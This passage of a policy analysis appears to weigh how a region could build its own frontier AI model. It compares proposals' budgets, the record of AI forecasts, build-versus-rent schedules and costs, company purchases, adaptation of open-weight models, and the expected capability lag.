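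Events of the past six months partly support his claim. American models have improved faster, and the November export rule extended chip licensing to five more countries. But Kimi K3 appeared five months after his window closed and was four to five months behind the leaders, so Chinese companies that were already close have not dropped out. The claim remains untested for newcomers because no national project has started a frontier-scale training run. Anthropic also made its prediction in a document meant to attract investors, and a lasting lead appeals to investors.

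*Europe 2031* reaches a similar conclusion about Europe's chances in language models. It proposes that Europe instead build far more data centres, partly with American companies, and form a coalition with other middle powers. In return, Europe would seek guaranteed access to American models. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the paper, had signed the Oxford blueprint only seven months earlier. He defended the scenario in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a Tech Policy Press debate with Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute.

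Buying access may not be the cheaper option. Kaltheuner calculates that the scenario's goal of 15% of the world's AI computing would require 55 gigawatts of capacity in Europe by 2031, which would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. That is about ten times the capacity in Leicht's plan, although American companies would pay for much of it. Kaltheuner also doubts the guarantee of access. In the scenario, the United States rations computing in 2029 and halves Europe's allocation.

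Her broader criticism also applies to Leicht's project. All these plans assume that the best models will stay clearly ahead, that their lead will be worth a great deal of money, and that countries without them will suffer. She points to Epoch AI's estimate of a three- to four-month lead and asks whether cheaper models might be good enough for most work. A government could lose hundreds of billions by acting on these assumptions if they are wrong, or its independence by ignoring them if they are right. The measured lag is longer under stricter rules and in cyber operations, so her argument is strongest for ordinary office work and weakest for defence.

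### Why the prices differ

| Proposal | Aim | Computing | Price | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | a frontier model for a coalition | 3 million chips | about $500 billion over four years | the US keeps selling chips, and hired researchers bring the know-how |
| Juijn and colleagues | new methods for trustworthy AI | 400,000 chips | €31.5 billion over three years | research can partly replace scale |
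| Abecassis and colleagues | a model at or near the frontier | pooled public sites and new ones | no total | countries agree to share, and researchers come home |
| *Against Comparative Advantage* | a fallback based on open models | no figure | no figure | American models usually stay available |
| *Europe 2031* | guaranteed access to American models | 15% of the world total | no total; largely private money | data centres and supply chains give Europe leverage |

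Leicht's budget is about $450–475 billion larger than the CERN for AI plan's. Chips and buildings account for more than half of the difference, political support for $80 billion and staff for $60 billion. Leicht budgets more for staff and political support because he expects American companies to compete for the staff and American diplomats to try to sway voters. Juijn and colleagues wrote the CERN for AI plan before the United States had cut off access to a model, and they budgeted for an institute that Washington had little reason to oppose.

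All these budgets include little money for know-how relative to its value. Leicht hopes to bring it in by hiring most of his technical staff from the leading companies before they become too secretive. If this works, the project might need fewer chips than he thinks, but if it fails, 3 million chips could produce another large model that, like Grok 3, doesn't take the lead.

### The EU's expert forum

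The EU's AI Office gathered a wider group of over 100 experts from companies, research, investment and governments, who first met in April 2026, two months before the June directive. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive and named computing and energy as the most urgent priorities for that period. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer law on training data and better ways to keep talent.

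The forum recommended a mix of building and buying. Members called models below the frontier an imperfect substitute for the best ones, and advised Europe to secure access together with trusted partners. Some wanted public money for selected high-risk projects, both within the current approach to AI and outside it. The published summary has no budget and doesn't rank these goals, so it would give a finance minister little help in deciding what to give up. Many members work for companies that would benefit from more spending on computing, though the evidence on data centres independently supports that priority.

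### How good such forecasts have been

All these plans depend on how fast the leading AI developers will move, and informed people have recently been poor judges of that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18.

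| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | apparently September 2026 |

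Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but his forecasts for the first two were still far off. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on two tests of research and software engineering, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. That error matters for governments that want a frontier model for cyber defence.

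Political forecasts can also place events too late. *Europe 2031* predicted that the United States would restrict foreign access to its best models in 2029, but the United States did so within days of the paper's publication.

Construction forecasts, by contrast, tend to be too optimistic, because many announced data centres open late or never. A national project's data centres will probably open late, and by then the leaders will probably be further ahead than its planners expected. Leicht's budget of two years and $500 billion allows for some growth in American computing but includes no reserve for construction delays. On the current trend, a year's delay would cut his chips' computing power, as a share of what a leading training run uses, to a fifth of what he had planned.

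## Default and accelerated schedules compared

Suppose a region with an economy and power grid like Germany's or South Korea's decides on March 1, 2027 to build its own model. It plans the 10²⁷ FLOP run from the worked example, on 100,000 GB300s or chips of equal speed, and wants to deploy the model to its ministries and selected companies. On the default path it builds a data centre under ordinary rules, and on the accelerated path it rents one.

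### How long each stage takes

The table gives a low and a high duration in months. Figures marked † are judgements, and the others come from the evidence in the last column.

| Stage | Default path | Accelerated path | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 12†–26 | 2†–5 | EU gigafactories, announcement to expected signing; South Korea's frontier project, announcement to start |
| Computing | 18–42 | 4–18 | gigafactory contracts and the estimate for Germany; Colossus 1 and New Carlisle |
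| Team | 6–18† | 3–6† | late starters, which had a first model within eight months |
| Experiments | 6–12† | 6–12† | one or two of Moonshot's six-month release cycles |
| Pre-training | 3–6 | 3–4 | worked example at 20–40% utilisation |
| Post-training | 3–6† | 3–4† | worked example with a fifth of the operations in reinforcement learning |
| Safety testing | 3†–6 | 1.5–3† | GPT-4; Claude Mythos Preview |
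| Qualified deployment | 1–6† | 1–2† | staged releases and government approval of cloud services |
| Decision to deployment | 46–104 | 20–36 | longest chain of dependent stages |

Each total is smaller than the sum of its column because some stages overlap. On the default path, the region hires its team during construction and runs experiments on the first chips while builders spend about a year filling the rest of the site. On the accelerated path, the team experiments on whatever chips it can rent until the large cluster is ready.

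Pre-training and post-training take about three months each if a fifth of the operations go to reinforcement learning, which runs at 10% utilisation compared with 40% for pre-training. A new team that achieves half those utilisation rates needs six months for each stage.

Real projects fit the middle of these ranges fairly well. The default midpoints give 49 months from the decision to the first running chips, compared with about 44 for the EU gigafactories if they open on time. On the accelerated path, the final run begins after 17 months, and South Korea could begin its final run about 17 months after announcing its frontier project in October 2026. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that 18 to 24 months is realistic for a large data centre alone, which is the fast end of the default range.

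### What each stage costs

Costs are in billions of dollars at today's prices.

| Stage | Default path | Accelerated path | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | under 0.1† | under 0.1† | none |
| Computing | 9–12.5 | rent, counted below | South Korea's June chip purchase; New Carlisle |
| Team | 0.4–1.7† | 0.8–2.8† | staff numbers at MiniMax and Zhipu |
| Experiments and data | 0.2–0.9† | 2.3†–11 | Korean data budgets; MiniMax's ratio of experiments to final runs |
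| Pre-training | 0.07–0.14 | 1.2–1.5 | electricity; Anthropic's rent |
| Post-training | 0.07–0.14† | 1.2–1.5† | electricity; Anthropic's rent |
| Safety testing | 0.02–0.2† | 0.6–1.3† | estimated cost of testing, plus rent |
| Qualified deployment, first year | 0.02–0.2† | 0.02–0.2† | chips for 1–10 million long answers a day |
| Total | 10–16 | 6–19 | |

On the default path, training looks almost free because the region has already bought the chips and pays only for electricity. On the accelerated path, 100,000 GB300s cost $380 million a month at the rate Anthropic pays. The team figures are based on 568 to 1,094 people, paid MiniMax's average on the default path and $1 million each on the accelerated path.

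The low totals are probably underestimates. The company records suggested a total of $10–28 billion for a run of this size, even without the extra chip time for reinforcement learning. At $6 billion, the accelerated project would spend less than three times the cost of its final run, whereas MiniMax spent seven times the cost of its own, so the region would need nearly everything to work the first time.

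The accelerated schedule therefore does not cost much more in cash. But when the rental ends, the region is left with a model and a team and no data centre, so it has to pay rent again for the next model.

### The longest chain

On the default path, the dependent stages are funding, computing, experiments, pre-training, post-training, testing and deployment. Their midpoints add up to 75 months, so the model would reach its first users in June 2033. Funding and computing take up 49 of those months.

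The next table changes one thing at a time on the default path, using the midpoints of both ranges.

| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Rent a cluster instead of building one | 18 |
| Approve the money at the accelerated pace | 15.5 |
| Run the experiments on rented chips during construction | 9 |
| Shorten testing and approval | 4 |
| Use the chips more efficiently | 2 |
| Hire faster | 0 |

Renting chips saves the most time, though its lead over faster funding is too small to be certain. Renting them only for the experiments saves more time relative to the money and effort involved than any other option, because it requires only a small cluster and no change to the region's procurement law. Faster hiring saves no time by itself, because the team would still have to wait for the data centre.

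All the changes together shorten the schedule to about 28 months, and the first users get the model in July 2029. Hiring a team and finishing the experiments then takes 13.5 months, longer than the 11 months needed for the cluster. So a region on this path that got its chips sooner would not finish earlier unless its researchers were also ready sooner.

### Renting a cluster abroad

The accelerated project needs the cluster for 14 to 23 months, including experiments and testing, and renting it for that long costs $5–9 billion. Rent would reach New Carlisle's purchase price of $12.5 billion after 33 months. Renting therefore makes sense for one model, but a region that plans several generations of models should build its own site while it rents.

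The landlord's government could stop the project, and so could the landlord if the contract can be ended on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic's can. The region can limit the damage by copying the unfinished model home every day. A model with a trillion parameters, plus the extra numbers needed for training, takes up roughly 16 terabytes, which a link of one terabit per second can copy in about two minutes. After a cut-off, the region would still have to find other chips, but it could resume training from the last copy.

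Owning the chips protects a region less than its government might expect. *The Cost of Control* (Scale AI, 2026) points out that many advanced chips depend on foreign driver updates, security patches and licence servers. Scale AI sells AI services to governments and has an interest in playing down the value of domestic hardware, but the technical point is correct.

### Buying a company

Meta's restart shows how fast a rich buyer can move. In April 2025, after a lukewarm reception for Llama 4, Mark Zuckerberg called Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI. Wang advised him to hire a few excellent people and be willing to start from scratch (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion, and Wang took over Meta's AI research. The deal took five to six weeks (Huxiu, *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕*, 2026).

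Meta's new laboratory started work in the summer of 2025. The company's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the laboratory's first model on April 8, 2026, about nine months later. In September, Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). But Meta did not release Muse Wonder, the first model it calls frontier-class, until October 12, over 15 months after the laboratory started work. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked no Meta model in its top four.

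Few regions could repeat this, because Meta already had data centres, experienced engineers and billions of users. It also expects to spend $130–145 billion on capital projects this year. Its finance chief, Susan Li, warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

For a European region, Mistral is the obvious company to buy. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained its newest model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Mistral's science team has grown from three people to about 300. At 40% utilisation, the training run would have used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of what the region plans. The same chip time would cost about $30 million at Anthropic's rate.

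In Mistral's own chart, Large 4 scored one point higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on a long software engineering test. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Large 4 a score of 38, the best for any model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. A buyer would get people who can run the whole process but have not yet matched the leaders.

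Leicht budgets $25 billion to buy about half of the AI companies in his coalition. If a purchase provided a team on the project's first day, the accelerated schedule would shorten by only 2.5 months, because the project would still have to wait for its cluster. The main benefit would be a lower risk of failure, which is hard to price. But $25 billion is more than the total cost of the accelerated programme in the table, so buying one company is more realistic than buying half of them.

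### Hiring from the leading laboratories

Experienced engineers are better value. At Leicht's figure of $5–8 million a year each, 50 of them would cost $250–400 million a year. If they raised utilisation by half, from the level assumed at the slow end of the schedule to the level assumed in the middle, pre-training and post-training together would take 8 months instead of 12. On a rented cluster, that would save $1.5 billion. They might also shorten the experiments.

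Leicht calls such hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become less useful as laboratories limit what each employee knows. A former employer may also sue if new recruits bring confidential documents or code. A government has to set clear rules on such material before it hires anyone, particularly if its project depends on American chips.

Money and chips don't guarantee success either. The American start-up Reflection AI has billion-dollar computing agreements, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). But by the companies' own figures, its first open model and the larger one Meta released a day earlier both scored below the top Chinese models on a widely used test of command-line work. Reflection is instead competing on the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese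 open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

### Starting from a foreign open-weight model

A region can skip most of the work by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. The team would continue pre-training on texts in the region's languages, do its own post-training for the ministries' tasks, and then test the model as it would any other.

Adapting an existing model takes little compute. If the region spent 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on adapting Kimi K3, 4,000 GB300s would finish the work in five weeks for about $17 million, even at 10% utilisation. That amount of compute is also well under a third of K3's estimated pre-training compute, so under the EU's guidelines the region would not take on the model developer's duties. With 150 to 300 staff, the project might cost $0.1–0.5 billion. It could deploy its first version 11 to 22 months after the decision.

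If the base model was 4 to 8 months behind the leaders at its release and the region needed 6 to 11 months to adapt, test and deploy it, the deployed model would be 10 to 19 months behind. Later versions should lag less, by about 7 to 12 months if a practised team switched to each new base model within three or four months.

#### Licence terms

"Open" models often come with conditions. According to Kan and colleagues, a company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year has to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. This might not affect a ministry that runs K3 for its own staff, but a national company that sells the adapted model to banks and hospitals could soon need permission from Beijing-based Moonshot. Mistral also planned a custom licence for Large 4.

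Some developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use and can't be withdrawn from someone who follows its terms. A region may do better with a slightly weaker model under such a licence, especially if it wants private companies to build on the result. Its lawyers should read the model's licence before training begins, because further training does not remove the licence's restrictions.

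#### Hidden dependence

An adapted model keeps running if its original developer disappears, so an order like the June directive would not have stopped it. But the region depends on that developer for the next base model. Scale AI cites reports that Beijing is considering export curbs on China's best models, including open-weight ones. Kan and colleagues describe a user in 2028 who is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody is releasing relevant new ones.

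The region also inherits decisions it can't inspect, because developers rarely publish their training data. The team won't know everything the model learned or what the developers left out. Further training can change the model's answers on politically sensitive questions, but that doesn't prove that no hidden behaviour remains. This may rule out a Chinese base model for a defence ministry.

Using an American or European base reduces this concern, but the project still depends on someone else's model. CNAS finds that three-fifths of the foreign models that national projects build on are American. Chinese bases were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Kazakhstan's national model reportedly has a proprietary Chinese base, and the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical help, so the project depends on another company's staff as well as a foreign model.

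A less visible drawback of adapting open models is that the team never learns to pre-train. If the supply of open models stopped, the region would be close to the start of the accelerated path, with better post-training skills and test data but no experience with large training runs. The region can avoid this by also training small models from scratch, at modest cost.

#### Does it count as national?

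South Korea would not count an adapted foreign model as a sovereign project, since it disqualified Naver just for using foreign encoders. CNAS does count such models if a government backs them.

Whether an adapted model counts as national should depend on what the government wants to protect. If it fears suddenly losing a service, an adapted model running on the government's own chips is enough. An adapted model is not enough if the government wants to keep improving its AI without foreign help, because the model then has to come from a team that could build the next one from scratch.

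A domestically built model doesn't necessarily work better, even in the local language. Scale AI says that homegrown models have mostly disappointed, and cites research suggesting that they often trail frontier models on the cultural and linguistic skills they were built for. It lists Singapore's SEA-LION among the exceptions. But CNAS found projects based on Alibaba's Qwen in Singapore too, so success there is weak evidence for training everything from scratch.

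For most regions, adapting an existing model is the best first step, whatever they do afterwards. It gives ministries a model they can use about a year before the accelerated schedule ends and several years before the default one does, and it gives the team users' tasks to train on. Researchers can also practice post-training before their own base model exists, which could shorten the final schedule by a month or more.

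### Testing during training

Mistral tested Large 4 while still training it. The company opened a preview on October 6 and gave developers, security experts and government authorities about three weeks with the model. Reinforcement learning continued during the preview and had raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores by the time Mistral published the weights at the end of October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

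The overlap saved up to three weeks, but it meant that outsiders examined a weaker version than the one anyone can now download. The released version has better cyber skills, which are among those that most need testing, and Mistral can't take the weights back if someone finds a problem.

A national project can get most of the benefit more safely. Its testers can practise on early versions of the model, look for abilities that are growing quickly and begin work on safeguards. They should then repeat the most important tests on the finished model. This approach might cut the final round of testing from three months to six weeks and save almost $600 million in rent. The added tests would cost a few million dollars in computing and take some of the specialists' time.

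### What money can't shorten

Even if a region had money, chips and a full team on the first day, the remaining stages would take 14.5 months, using the low figure for each. Meta, which came as close to that position as any newcomer will, took more than 15 months.

More chips let researchers test more ideas at once, but experiments still take time because researchers have to see one result before they choose the next test. More chips also shorten the final training run, if a cloud provider has enough of them in one place. Reinforcement learning speeds up less, because a single attempt at a long task may take hours no matter how many chips are used.

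Turning a capable model into a reliable product also takes longer than it seems. Wang told the interviewer David Senra that Meta built a prototype of its personal assistant, Muse, in one to two weeks in early 2026. The team then spent seven months making it reliable. It listed more than a hundred abilities, then tested and trained each one. A ministry that needs an assistant for tax cases should expect similar work, though it can begin with fewer tasks.

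Scale AI considers talent the slowest reserve to build up, because a government can reserve computing power and copy data during a crisis, but it needs people who already know how to use both.

### What hurry risks

If a crash forced the accelerated project to restart pre-training halfway through, the project would lose less than two months and about $0.7 billion. It would lose far more time if the run finished but produced a mediocre model, because the team would discover the problem only after months of training. This happened to Meta with Llama 4, whose successor came a year later. Skipping the nine months of experiments is therefore not worth the risk unless the team has already trained a similar model.

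The accelerated schedule also weakens security. To hire 500 people within six months, the project would have to let many of them start before fully vetting them. On a rented site, the landlord's staff would also have physical access to the machines. The region can limit access to the weights to a few dozen people while the others work on smaller models, but this slows the research somewhat.

Cutting the safety tests would save at most three months out of 28, at the risk of losing the ministries' trust. Those months look easiest to cut late in the project, when the project is paying rent and politicians have announced a date. The region should therefore set its release criteria before the final run, when it is easier to be honest about them.

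### Capability lag at deployment

How far behind the model will be depends on when its final run starts. Suppose leading runs reached 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2026 and keep growing fivefold a year, while the compute needed to match any given model falls by a factor of g a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that starts t years after early 2026 then matches a leading model from L years earlier, where

g^L = 5^(t − L)

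The right side is how much larger the leader's run was than the project's. The left side is how much better methods have become since. Solving for the lag gives

L = t × ln 5 ÷ (ln g + ln 5)

The best followers have achieved a g of at least 16, and Epoch AI's general estimate of g for pre-training is 3. A new team's g probably falls between these values. On the accelerated path, the run starts about 29 months after early 2026, which gives a lag of 11 to 17 months.

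On the default path, the run starts after 70 months and the lag is 26 to 42 months. But the region would buy its chips years later, when the same money would buy over five times as much compute at the current rate of improvement, and this reduces the lag to 21 to 34 months. The leaders' growth must also slow eventually, because on the current trend a single leading run would cost about $2 trillion by the time the project starts its own. If their compute grew only threefold a year, the lag would be 15 to 26 months.

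The region would therefore probably lag the leaders by about 1 to 1.5 years on the accelerated schedule and 1.5 to 3 years on the default schedule. Both lags could be longer, since the formula assumes the region gets from the start of its training run to deployment as quickly as the leaders do.

On either schedule, the new model would probably be weaker than the best free Chinese model available at its release, if Chinese developers stay four to eight months behind the frontier and keep publishing their models. The region would be paying for control and for the ability to build its next model.

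Cutting the accelerated path's lag to six months would require a final run 5 to 13 times as large, which would cost $13–29 billion in rent, not counting experiments or staff. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* doubts that separate national projects costing a few billion dollars each can change the strategic balance when five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Several countries could share the larger run, but agreeing on who pays would lengthen the funding stage.
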